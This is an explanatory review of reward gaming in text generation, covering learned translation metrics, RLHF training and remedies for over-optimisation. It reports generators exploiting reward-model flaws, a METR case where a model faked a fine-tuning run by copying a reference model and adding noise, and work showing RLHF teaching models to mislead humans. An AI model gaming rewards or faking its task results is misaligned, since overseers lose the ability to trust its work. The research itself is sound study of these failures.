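# Remedies for reward gaming in natural language generation, and the unsolved problems of learned evaluation metrics

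## How text generators are trained on learned metrics

Natural language generation (NLG) is the use of computer programs, called generators, to write text such as translations, summaries and replies in a dialogue. Developers usually begin by training a generator to imitate human examples. They then often train it further to score well on an automatic measure of quality. This measure may be a learned metric, which is a model trained on human judgments to score text. Learned metrics make mistakes, and training tends to push the generator toward text that they overrate, so the scores rise while the text stays poor or gets worse. Researchers call this reward gaming. They have proposed many remedies but disagree about which ones work.

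### Scoring one translation

*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) includes a Czech sentence whose reference text, a trusted translation used for comparison, is "It was like having felt a draught from a grave." The machine translation differs only in using "draft" instead of "draught".

The oldest of the common scores is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) introduced in *Bleu*. It counts the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that a translation shares with the reference, typically up to length four, according to the online bibliography *N-Gram Matching Metrics*. If the full stop counts as a word, the machine translation has 11 words and the reference contains 10 of them. The two sentences also share 8 of 10 word pairs, 6 of 9 triples and 4 of 8 runs of four. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these fractions and lowers it for translations shorter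 than the reference, which this one is not:

$$\text{BLEU}=\left(\tfrac{10}{11}\cdot\tfrac{8}{10}\cdot\tfrac{6}{9}\cdot\tfrac{4}{8}\right)^{1/4}\approx 0.70$$

That is a large penalty for an American spelling, and BLEU would have given the same score if the machine had written "horse". A free but accurate translation, such as "I felt as if a chill from the tomb had touched me", gets zero because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), a study of translations of the Greek medical writer Galen, some translations with near-perfect human scores got less than 0.20 from BLEU.

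*BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) is a learned metric built on BERT, a pretrained language model. BERT takes the reference and the translation together as input, and an added final layer outputs one number. Sellam and colleagues trained the model to minimise the squared difference between that number and a human rating. Ratings are scarce, often a few thousand, so they first trained it on about 6.5 million altered Wikipedia sentences, some with words dropped or replaced, others translated into another language and back. A metric of this type can in principle penalise a near-synonym less than a wrong word. They also warned that text generators improve over time, so a metric trained on ratings from 2015 may fail to tell the best systems of 2019 apart.

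*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) compares a translation with the source sentence as well as the reference. A multilingual model turns all three into vectors, and a small network is trained to predict the human rating from the products and differences of those vectors. Another version learns from rankings, and its training moves the better of two translations closer to the source and the reference than the worse one.

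MetricX-25, described by Juraska and colleagues, is built on Gemma 3, an open-weights language model with 12 billion parameters. Its input specifies the languages, including the national variety, and the type of human score it should predict. In direct assessment, mostly non-expert raters score a translation from 0 to 100. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error, and the penalty is generally one point for a minor error and five for a major one. In ESA, a newer scheme, expert raters mark the errors and then give an overall score out of 100.

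All of these scores can use a reference, but often there is none. Quality estimation scores a translation using only the source, without a reference. CometKiwi, by Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022), is a well-known example. *An Explainable Approach to Document-level Translation Evaluation with Topic Modeling* (2026) describes its computation, which resembles COMET's without the reference. A multilingual model encodes the Czech source and the English output, and a small network maps the two vectors, their difference and their product to a score. This is convenient for training because any source sentence can be used. But language coverage is uneven. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), a study of Pali, points out that most work on quality estimation concerns modern language pairs with established test data.

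The remaining option is an LLM judge, a large language model prompted or trained to rate text. In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) gave GPT models the source, the translation and, in one variant, the reference. They prompted the models to score the translation from 0, for "no meaning preserved", to 100, for "perfect meaning and grammar".

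Kocmi and Federmann then checked how often each metric ranked two translation systems in the same order as professional annotators. On test data from 2022, BLEU agreed with the annotators on 70.8% of pairs, CometKiwi on 78.8%, COMET on 83.9%, BLEURT on 84.7% and an early MetricX on 85.0%. GPT-4 reached 89.8% with reference translations and 87.6% without. But these figures are based on each system's average score, while training needs a score for each output. On single segments, GPT-4 was slightly behind the best trained metrics. Kocmi and Federmann suspect this was partly because of ties, as about 60% of GPT-4's scores without a reference were exactly 95.

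Researchers disagree about which type is now better. *COMET-poly* (2025) describes prompting an LLM for a score as the state of the art, whereas Juraska and colleagues wrote two months later that the most successful metrics are trained neural models. Good average agreement with human ratings can still hide serious failures. In the Galen study, human evaluators scored the catastrophic passages 56.7 points lower than the others, but COMET scored them only 4.8% lower.

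### From ratings to a trained generator

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) describe a three-step scheme that covers a large class of training methods.

People rate a set of generated texts by scoring each one, marking its errors, or choosing the better of two outputs for the same input. In a July 2023 talk, Pang and colleagues showed how marked errors are represented as data. In a translation that begins "state-owned enterprises and advantageous private enterprises", the word "advantageous" is labeled 0 because an annotator had marked it as an error, and the words around it are labeled 1.

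**Fit a reward model.** A reward model is a learned metric in the role of training signal. BLEURT is a metric when researchers compare finished systems with it, and a reward model when they train a generator on it. For numerical ratings the fit is ordinary regression. For pairwise choices the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula that converts comparisons into scores. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of output $y$ for input $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

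$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Two outputs with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises that probability to about 0.73. Training adjusts $r$ to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only differences between scores affect the formula, so a score of 3 means little without the scores of other outputs for the same input.

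**Train the generator to maximise the score.** A generator writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and draws each from a probability distribution. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, researchers call the generator the policy and write it $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Policy gradient methods let the generator produce outputs, score them with the reward model, and then make the high-scoring outputs more probable:

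$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(R(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $R$ is the score from the reward model and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average score so far. Training makes outputs that score above the baseline more likely and outputs that score below it less likely. The formula doesn't take into account why an output scored well, so a translation that scores well because of a mistake in the reward model gets the same weight as a good translation with the same score.

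Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method commonly used to train large language models, samples a group of outputs for the same input and subtracts the group's mean score from each output's score as a baseline. It usually also divides the result by the spread of the group's scores, and it doesn't need a second network to predict the reward. Pang and colleagues, who used a basic policy gradient method, treat the choice of algorithm as separate from gaming, because any algorithm that achieves high reward may do so with bad text. Best-of-N leaves the generator unchanged, samples N outputs and keeps the one that the metric scores highest.

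Developers seldom maximise the score alone. They keep a copy of the starting model, the generator as it was before reward training, and add a KL penalty, a charge that grows as the new generator's output distribution departs from the old one. The name comes from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the departure. With $\pi_0$ for the starting model, the usual objective for an input $x$ is

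$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The coefficient $\beta$ controls the size of the penalty for departing from the reference model. An output that is equally likely under both models adds nothing to the penalty, and one that the generator is now ten times as likely to produce adds about $2.3\beta$ each time it appears.

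### Reward gaming

Training maximises a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, the quality that people want. Developers can usually measure the true reward only by asking people. In reward gaming, the proxy reward rises during training while true quality stagnates or falls. Quality often improves at first, and training beyond its peak is called over-optimisation. The reward model may rely on a spurious correlation, a feature that goes with high ratings in the data without causing quality. It may also fail because of covariate shift, where the generator starts to produce kinds of text that the reward model's training data did not cover. Developers may miss the problem if they evaluate the generator with the same metric they used to train it, or a closely related one, which researchers call metric interference.

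In an early example, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017, *Deal or No Deal?*) trained agents to negotiate the division of books, hats and balls through written dialogue. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 human dialogues, then practised with a partner for points. The reward was the game's score, not a learned metric, and did not depend on good English. When the researchers updated both partners during practice, the agents' language diverged from human language, so the researchers froze one partner and gave the other an imitation update after every four reinforcement updates. Pang and colleagues describe the result as "nonsensical" sentences, which goes somewhat further than the original paper. Lewis and colleagues print no garbled dialogue, and they judged the great majority of the new sentences they examined to be fluent.

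The scores in the same paper show that the gain from reinforcement learning did not carry over to people. Training raised the agent's average from 5.4 to 7.1 points out of 10 against the frozen partner, but its average against people fell slightly, from 4.7 to 4.3. The share of human games that ended in a deal fell from 76.5% to 67.3%. Lewis and colleagues explain that their reward-trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked on the simulated partner, while people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

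Reward gaming leaves the reward mechanism unchanged, whereas in reward tampering the system alters the mechanism, for instance by executing code in a video game that changes the reward. Pang and colleagues avoid the phrase "reward hacking" because it also covers tampering. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* discusses another ambiguity in the phrase. Some writers use it to mean exploiting a flawed training reward, which is the sense closest to reward gaming, and others use it to mean cheating on a task set in the prompt. In one case of such cheating, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked a model to speed up a fine-tuning script, and the model copied a finished reference model and added random noise to simulate the training. A model can learn to do this without any flaw in its training reward.

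Many examples of reward gaming were already known from games, such as a boat in a racing game that circled to hit targets and never finished the course. Pang and colleagues drew NLG researchers' attention to the problem. In their experiments, generators learned undesired behavior even when their reward models did well on test data. They also reviewed possible remedies.

Proposed remedies for reward gaming fall into five broad groups. The first is to repair the rating data by correcting bad annotations and collecting judgments on the generator's newest outputs. The second is to make the reward model more robust, so that irrelevant features and unfamiliar text distort its scores less. The third is to restrain the generator by keeping it close to the starting model or by imposing a distributional constraint, which is a requirement on the whole set of outputs, such as the share that has some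 property. The fourth is to partly replace the learned score with checks, written principles or fixed data. The fifth, based on the more sceptical view that no proxy is fully safe, is to limit how hard developers optimise any of them.

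## How a learned metric comes to reward bad text

A learned metric can underrate good text or overrate bad text. Training makes the underrated good text rarer, so the generator loses some outputs that people would have liked, and it makes the overrated bad text more common. In a May 2023 talk on the work of Pang and colleagues, co-author He He treated underrating good text as tolerable and overrating bad text as a potential loophole.

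Pang and colleagues identified three reasons a learned metric can overrate bad text: systematic annotation errors, spurious correlations that arise even when every rating is correct, and covariate shift. They reproduced all three with Sudoku puzzles. They also found cases in translation and summarisation, but none caused by annotation errors.

A finished Sudoku grid has 81 cells, and it is valid if no digit from 1 to 9 repeats in any row, column or 3×3 block. Read row by row, the grid is a sequence of digits. The generator receives the first 36 to 80 digits and has to write the rest, much as a language model continues a sentence. The reward model is a small classifier that outputs the probability that the finished grid is valid. Sudoku is useful here because the researchers could plant a flaw in the ratings and then check every output against the rules, which nobody can do for translations.

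### Annotation errors

For the experiment on annotation errors, Pang and colleagues made a million grids and labeled half valid and half invalid. Of the grids labeled valid, 500 were actually invalid, or 0.05% of the whole data set. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. The design imitates a systematic mistake by annotators. In their July 2023 slides, Pang and colleagues give the example of annotators who carelessly mark every text containing "according to Wikipedia" as truthful. In the May talk, He He suggested that such mistakes may become more common as models improve, because people may take a formal, authoritative answer to be more accurate than it is.

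The classifier agreed with 99.3% of the labels in a held-out test set. But when the researchers gave it 1,000 full-length invalid grids ending in 7, it judged all of them valid. The test set could not have revealed this error, because only about 25 of its 50,000 grids would end in 7, and those are also mislabeled as valid, so the classifier's mistake counts as a correct answer.

A generator that only imitated the grids labeled valid completed 74.7% of its grids correctly, even though its training data contained the same 500 bad examples. With reinforcement learning, the average reward rose above 0.8, which should mean that more than 80% of the grids were valid, but the true share stayed below 15% throughout training. About 85% of the outputs ended in 7, compared with 0.1% of the reference continuations. Imitation tends to reproduce a rare error at about the rate it occurs in the data, but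 reward training made this one several hundred times more common.

The loophole was also fairly narrow. When Pang and colleagues tried 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 7 but had too few digits, the classifier rejected them all. It had learned to overrate full-length grids ending in 7, and the generator came to produce them. Correcting the 500 labels would presumably have closed the loophole, but someone would first have had to notice what those grids had in common.

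### Misleading patterns in correct ratings

In the next experiment, every label was correct. The data consisted of 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 random invalid ones. Nine random digits are almost never all different, so 99.9% of the invalid grids had a repeated digit in the last row. A classifier could be nearly perfect by checking only the last row. The one trained here reached 99.9% accuracy on test data.

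The table sorts the outputs from the first 1,500 steps of reward training.

| Output | Number | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Valid grid | 9,638 | 0.999 |
| Invalid grid, no repeated digit in the last row | 123,645 | 0.983 |
| Invalid grid, repeated digit in the last row | 13,053 | 0.670 |

A valid Sudoku grid has no repeats in any of its 27 rows, columns and blocks, but almost all of the available reward came from the last row. An invalid grid gained about 0.31 in reward if its last row had no repeats, and getting everything else right as well added less than 0.02. The generator learned to avoid repeats in the last row, and 92.8% of the grids that passed this check were invalid. Better annotators would not have helped, because the labels contained no errors.

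Pang and colleagues found the same kind of failure in Chinese-English translation. They used MQM annotations that covered at most the five most serious errors in each translation. Their reward model predicted whether each token lay outside any marked error, with about 80% accuracy. They then trained a translation model to maximise these predictions. The reward rose, but the translations did not improve. The model's BLEU score was 23.1 before reward training and no higher than 21.0 in any run afterwards.

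During training, ellipses spread to more than three quarters of the translations. Only 0.3% of the examples used to train the reward model contained "...", and the experts had not marked 98.3% of these ellipses as errors. That is reasonable, since translators seldom use an ellipsis wrongly. But the reward model gave ellipses nearly the maximum score wherever they appeared.

In other runs the favoured token was "conduct". It made up 0.01% of all tokens in the annotated data, and about 95% of its occurrences had no error mark. A sentence about 66 countries that had reported evidence of Zika transmission became one in which they "have been able to conduct the evidence". In another run the phrase "in accordance with" began to appear often. In their slides, Pang and colleagues compare removing such features one at a time to a game of whack-a-mole. They suspect that if developers suppressed one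 token, the model would turn to others, or to patterns harder for people to recognise.

BLEU is a crude measure of quality, as the Galen study showed, so a two-point drop would not prove much by itself. The printed translations are stronger evidence because they are plainly nonsense.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a related case in much larger models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI traced the increase to a reward meant to encourage an optional, playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers with either word higher than answers to the same problem with neither. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

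The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions. During training, the two words became more common in those answers by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only to answers with the instructions. OpenAI also points to a feedback loop, in which developers reuse a model's outputs as training examples for later models. It found many such examples in the training data for GPT-5.5. An out-of-place mention of a goblin does little harm, so this problem is milder than the nonsensical translations. But it shows that a small stylistic preference in a reward can spread through a commercial system for months before its developers find the source.

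### Text unlike the rated examples

In the third Sudoku experiment, all 400,000 rated grids ended in 1. The classifier reached 96.5% accuracy on test grids, which also ended in 1. It misjudged only one of 1,000 invalid grids with that ending, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in other digits. During training, the reward rose above 0.8 while fewer than 10% of the completed grids were valid.

The data contained no evidence about the other endings, so the classifier's scores for them were more or less arbitrary. The scores could just as well have been low, and reward training would then not have favoured those grids. This makes covariate shift hard to predict from the ratings alone. An auditor searching the data for bad labels or suspicious correlations would have found neither.

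AgreeSum is a summarisation task in which a summary has to be faithful to every article in a group. Pang and colleagues trained a classifier on human judgments of faithfulness and used it as the reward. The classifier reached 79% accuracy on development data. The shortest summary that people had judged had seven tokens. After training with this reward, more than 90% of the generated summaries had two tokens or fewer.

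The classifier may not have been wrong here. A two-token summary contains almost no information, so it can hardly contradict an article, and Pang and colleagues concede that such a summary might technically count as faithful. The developers wanted summaries that were informative as well as faithful, but they didn't need to specify this as long as every rated summary had a reasonable length. A more accurate faithfulness classifier might have led to the same result.

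In the last case, Pang and colleagues trained a German-English translation model on a small version of BLEURT itself, and the model's average BLEURT score on test data rose from 63.9 to 65.5. They then measured repetition in its translations of source sentences longer than 180 tokens, as the share of three-token sequences that had already occurred in the same translation.

The ratings used to train BLEURT included very few long or repetitive translations. Only 58 of the 247,157 rated translations had more than 40% repetition, and about one in 10,000 was longer than 180 tokens. BLEURT did not penalise repetition in the training samples with long source sentences. It gave an average of 42.7 to translations with more than 40% repetition and 42.3 to those with less than 20%. As training continued, translations of long sentences became more repetitive and their BLEURT scores rose, even with the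 stronger KL penalties that the researchers tried. Reference translations of similar sentences had 12% repetition. One output with almost 40% ends in a long string of "and then" and "you know". The problem probably did not show in the average score because sentences of this length are uncommon.

### Why training amplifies a rare error

In most of these experiments the reward model did very well on test data and badly on the generator's outputs. The test data stay the same, but each update shifts the generator's outputs toward whatever the reward model scores highly.

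Suppose the starting model produces some bad pattern once in a thousand outputs and the reward model overrates it. When the pattern turns up in a batch, it scores above the baseline, and the update makes it slightly more probable. Later batches therefore contain it slightly more often, and each occurrence brings another update in the same direction. Ordinary sampling is enough to find the reward model's mistake, without any deliberate search. As the pattern spreads, the average score rises and the pattern's lead over the average shrinks. Growth slows only when nearly every output contains the pattern. By then the outputs all score about the same, so the reward provides little further training signal.

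Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, compare this process to natural selection. Evolutionary biologists describe competition between types with the replicator equation:

$$\dot p_i=p_i\,(f_i-\bar f)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of outputs of type $i$, $\dot p_i$ is the rate at which that share changes, $f_i$ is the type's average advantage in reward, and $\bar f$ is the average over all outputs. Types that do better than average grow in proportion to how common they already are. If a pattern has a constant lead over everything else, its odds grow exponentially. It then takes about as long to go from 0.1% of outputs to 1% as from 1% to 9%, or from 9% to 50%. A developer who inspects a few hundred outputs early in training could easily miss the pattern.

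For GRPO, Rad and colleagues derive a variant for the simple case in which outputs are either good or bad. If $p$ is the share of bad outputs and $\eta$ the learning rate,

$$\dot p=\eta\,[p(1-p)]^2\,(f_{\text{bad}}-f_{\text{good}})$$

The squared factor is about 0.0001 when 1% of outputs are bad and 0.0625 when half of them are, so for the same difference in advantage, bad outputs spread more than 600 times as fast at 50% as at 1%. If $p$ is exactly zero, it stays at zero, so in this model reward training can change how common a behavior is but cannot create one that the starting model never produces.

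*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a practical test of this reasoning. Before reward training, the developers measured how common each behavior was and how much higher the reward function scored it than the alternatives. They fitted one more constant to a single training run and reused it for others. With these numbers, they could predict whether a given misbehavior would become more or less common under different reward functions. Behaviors that scored no higher or lower than the alternatives stayed about as common as they were at the start.

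### Which errors take over

Pang and colleagues wanted to show that reward gaming exists in text generation, and they did not measure how often it happens. Their models were small even for 2022. The Sudoku generators had 43,000 parameters, and the largest text generator, the summariser, had 406 million. In the Sudoku experiments they chose the KL coefficient that gave the highest proxy reward, which favours gaming, and they acknowledge that a larger coefficient might have given better outputs with a lower proxy reward. They judged the translations and summaries by BLEU, repetition and length rather than by human ratings. The problem persists in larger models. *Translation with Thought* (2026) reports vague paraphrases and copied source words after training on COMET-type metrics alone, and *Mending the Holes* (2026) proposes a remedy for similar gaming in multilingual translation. Pang and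 colleagues left open what makes one error easier to exploit than another.

Later work has studied this question mostly in mathematics and programming, where the reward comes from a verifier that marks each answer right or wrong. A verifier need not be a learned metric, but the training works the same way and the true reward is easy to compute. Rad and colleagues studied verifiers that make random errors. They summarise a verifier by $J$, the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Their model predicts that errors slow learning but do not change where it ends, as long as $J$ is above zero. Their experiments with Python programming also found the boundary at zero.

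The first Sudoku classifier's accuracy of 99.3% on balanced data corresponds to an excellent $J$ of about 0.99, yet most of the generator's grids were invalid. This happened because the classifier's errors were concentrated on grids ending in 7. Once such grids dominated the outputs, the classifier accepted most of the invalid grids it received. Its $J$ on those outputs must have been far below 0.99, although its $J$ on the test set had not changed.

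In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic verifier errors. They trained two language models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and planted different errors in an otherwise perfect verifier. Moderate random errors only delayed learning, as did systematic rejection of correct answers, even when the verifier rejected everything in English. In that case, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

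Verifiers that systematically accepted wrong answers did lasting damage, but the amount depended on which answers they accepted. In one run the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and in another any answer containing "python". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for an accurate verifier. The model trained with "Certainly" opened politely and then mostly did the sum correctly, while the one trained with "python" wrote something that looked like code and followed it with an invented result.

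Egashira and colleagues capture this difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. For a trigger $t$, they take every output $y$ that contains it and average the advantage $A^*(y)$ that these outputs would have had under a perfect verifier:

$$C(t)=\mathbb{E}\big[A^*(y)\mid y\text{ contains }t\big]$$

$C(t)$ is positive if outputs with the trigger are better than average and negative if they are worse. When a trigger was common at the start and had a negative $C(t)$, accuracy collapsed. Triggers with a positive $C(t)$ tended to stop progress at a mediocre level, even some that were rare at first, because they spread along with the correct answers. Rare triggers with a negative $C(t)$ usually died out.

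The first Sudoku experiment does not fit this last finding very well. Endings in 7 were presumably rare in the starting model, and in the data they occurred only in invalid grids, but they took over anyway. The two studies differ in model size, training algorithm and task, and it's hard to say which of these differences matters. A rare and harmful pattern will not necessarily disappear by itself.

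Another of their experiments shows that a verifier's overall error rate can be a poor guide to how well it trains models. The verifier accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, whether too high or too low. The researchers then halved this range by accepting wrong answers on only one side. The new verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the models ended up worse, possibly because the reward now pushed them consistently towards overestimates or underestimates.

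Gupta and Joshi draw the same general conclusion from the wider literature, that whether the generator can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. But 44 of the 46 studies that trained a generator used Qwen models, and most of the tasks were mathematical, so the evidence is narrower than the number of studies suggests. Their survey largely leaves out reward models trained on human preferences, although it includes LLM judges, which are closer to learned metrics than unit tests are.

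These judges' errors can be just as easy to exploit. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which the judge overrated generic opening phrases, and 94.26% of the outputs ended up consisting of the words "Thought Process:". In other work they review, researchers planted eight biases in LLM judges to see how soon training would exploit them. Training exploited six of the biases after between 68 and 478 steps, taking longer when the bias was less related to the task, and never exploited the other two.

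## Repairing the data from which the reward is learned

The most optimistic explanation of reward gaming is that the ratings are at fault. A reward model learns what people want from ratings, so it makes mistakes where those ratings are missing, noisy or biased. If the gaps are filled and the errors corrected, the mistakes should disappear, and developers can keep using a learned reward and the same training algorithm.

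Pang and colleagues' Sudoku experiments support this view fairly well. Wrong labels caused the first failure, and grids missing from the data caused the third. The second failure also supports it, even though every label was correct, because adding a few thousand invalid grids without repeats in the last row would probably have made the classifier use the rest of the puzzle.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training on a reward model fitted to human judgments. The researchers trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, tasks for which they knew the right answers. The models' accuracy barely improved when the reward imitated human judgments but did improve when the reward was actual correctness, so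 the training method could work if the reward was right.

Deleting bad ratings is the simplest repair, though it can't supply missing judgments. In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) report that for an earlier version of MetricX they left out the 2021 direct assessments of translations into English because these made the metric worse. They also left out most of the 2022 ones because the quality of crowdworkers' ratings had been declining.

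### Rating the generator's newest outputs

Iterated annotation collects new ratings of the generator's outputs as training proceeds, so developers don't have to predict its flaws in advance. Suppose a translation model begins to fill its sentences with ellipses because the reward model overrates them. The developers stop training, sample translations from the current model and ask people to compare them. The raters prefer the versions without stray ellipses, so refitting the reward model with these comparisons lowers its score for the pattern. The developers then train the translation model again and repeat the process when another bad pattern spreads.

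Pang and colleagues trace the approach to work by Stiennon and colleagues (2020) on summarisation and by Bai and colleagues (2022) on AI assistants. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), Bai and colleagues adopted it because their reward model was unreliable at high scores, where they had few ratings. Mistakes there matter most because reward training pushes outputs towards high scores.

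In 2025, Wolf and colleagues described iterated annotation as widespread in industry but found no systematic study of whether it cures over-optimisation or only postpones it, so they ran a small simulation to test this. The generator had 410 million parameters and the main reward model 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human raters, and its score also counted as the true reward. In each of four rounds, this larger model compared pairs of the generator's answers to 1,000 instructions.

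With one round of ratings, the true reward fell below zero once the generator's KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that divergence. The gap between proxy and true reward also narrowed with each round, but the gains shrank after the third, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every variant.

The best variant trained the reward model on all the ratings collected so far. Training on only the latest ratings was worse, and training on a sample of the same size from all rounds was only slightly better. The amount of data therefore seems to have mattered more than keeping examples of old mistakes. However, training the reward model on all the ratings takes more compute with every round.

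Wolf and colleagues also compared starting points for each round and found that returning to the original model was the most reliable. When they continued from the latest generator, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Its outputs had become less varied by then, which leaves reward training with fewer good alternatives to reinforce. Correcting the reward model may therefore not be enough to fix a generator that has already over-optimised.

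New ratings also go out of date quickly. In every round, the distribution of the reward model's scores drifted away from that of the true scores again as the generator's outputs became less like the rated ones. The drift was fastest in the first round.

### Writing the missing examples

If developers can anticipate a flaw, they can create bad examples themselves. For MetricX-24, Juraska and colleagues automatically damaged or replaced translations from earlier evaluation campaigns in 49 language pairs. They needed no raters because they assigned each result a score themselves on the MQM scale, where 25 is the worst.

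The test measured how often the metric scored a bad translation below the original one. The table compares versions of the metric trained on the same ratings, with and without the synthetic examples.

| Synthetic translation | Penalty assigned | Correct without synthetic data | Correct with synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 25 | 51.4% | 94.1% |
| Random words | 25 | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Fluent but unrelated sentence | 25 | 81.0% | 99.1% |
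| Part of the text missing | 5–25 | 68.8% | 96.3% |
| Final punctuation missing | 1 | 83.7% | 85.0% |

Without the synthetic data, the metric was little better than chance at telling a translation from an empty string. People rarely rate empty translations, so the ratings contained little evidence that they are bad. The repair needed few synthetic examples, with one of each kind for every 5,000 ordinary examples in the last stage of training.

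The metric's agreement with human raters hardly changed, so ordinary test data would not have revealed the weakness or the repair. Its accuracy in ranking translations of the same segment rose from 61.2% to 61.8% for English-German and fell from 54.6% to 54.4% for one set of Chinese-English data.

The punctuation examples barely helped. Juraska and colleagues made them by removing the final punctuation mark from reference translations, which they assumed were otherwise perfect. They suspect that many references had other errors, so poor translations received a penalty of only one point. Developers can therefore introduce annotation errors of their own when they create synthetic data.

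Juraska and colleagues kept a small proportion of these examples in MetricX-25. However, the test covers only flaws the developers had already thought of, and a generator trained on the metric might exploit others.

Spurious correlations are harder to repair in this way, because developers often don't know which irrelevant features the reward model relies on. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) proposes Crome, a method that doesn't require a list of these features. A large language model first identifies the features that should determine the quality of an answer, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of them, while changing as little else as possible. The original and the rewrite form a counterfactual pair, which shows how the rating should change if only that feature changes.

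Crome also takes pairs of answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Both answers are now equally useless, so the correct label is a tie. If the reward model gives the longer answer a higher score anyway, training reduces the difference. With $\Delta$ for the difference between the two scores and $\sigma(\Delta)=1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$ for the Bradley-Terry probability, the loss for a tie is

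$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}}=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

This is lowest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and it rises to about 0.81 when one score is a point higher. The developers never have to specify that length is irrelevant.

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with robust reward model training (RRM), an earlier method by Liu and colleagues (2024) that adds comparisons which don't depend on the question. They used RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. With a 9-billion-parameter base model that compares answers directly, ordinary training reached 81.2%, RRM 82.5% and Crome 87.8%. Most of Crome's advantage over RRM came from questions about safety and reasoning. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, Crome led RRM by only two points and did worse on difficult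 chat questions.

Every version trained with the tie examples did better than one trained only on the improved and degraded answers. Pairing an answer with its paraphrase is a more obvious way to teach a reward model to ignore style, but Srivastava and colleagues point out that the paraphrase may accidentally change the content.

A reward model trained with Crome is still affected by irrelevant changes. On a second benchmark, which paraphrases the answers or adds irrelevant text, its accuracy was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, compared with a drop of 21.5% for RRM. The method also relies on the language model to list the features that make an answer good, and any feature missing from that list gets no counterfactual pairs.

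The main tests with a generator used best-of-N sampling. With 32 samples per question, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 44.8% of the time and the ordinary reward model's choice 21.9% of the time, and it called the rest ties. Crome's margin widened as N rose from 4 to 32, but choosing among 32 samples puts much less optimization pressure on a reward model than thousands of training steps do.

### Updating the reward model and the translator in turn

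Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RIVAL*, applied the idea of iterated annotation to translation without collecting human ratings. They worked mainly at Bilibili, a Chinese video company, and wanted to translate colloquial subtitles into English. They transcribed real videos by speech recognition and grouped the sentences in tens. They paired strong translations from GPT-4o with weak ones from Qwen2.5-7B-Chat, the model they wanted to improve, and trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model to score the strong translation in each pair higher.

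This reward model was 99.5% accurate, but training the translator on it failed. The reward rose steadily and the translations stayed a normal length, yet they were worse than those of a model trained only to imitate GPT-4o's translations. Some contained material that was not in the source and still received high scores. When GPT-4o judged the outputs, they first moved closer to the strong translations and then further away.

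Li and colleagues attribute the high accuracy to the uniformity of the data. The reward model only had to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from those of one smaller model, which was probably possible by easier means than checking the meaning, much as the Sudoku classifier could check only the last row. Once training changed the smaller model's outputs, the old differences were no longer reliable.

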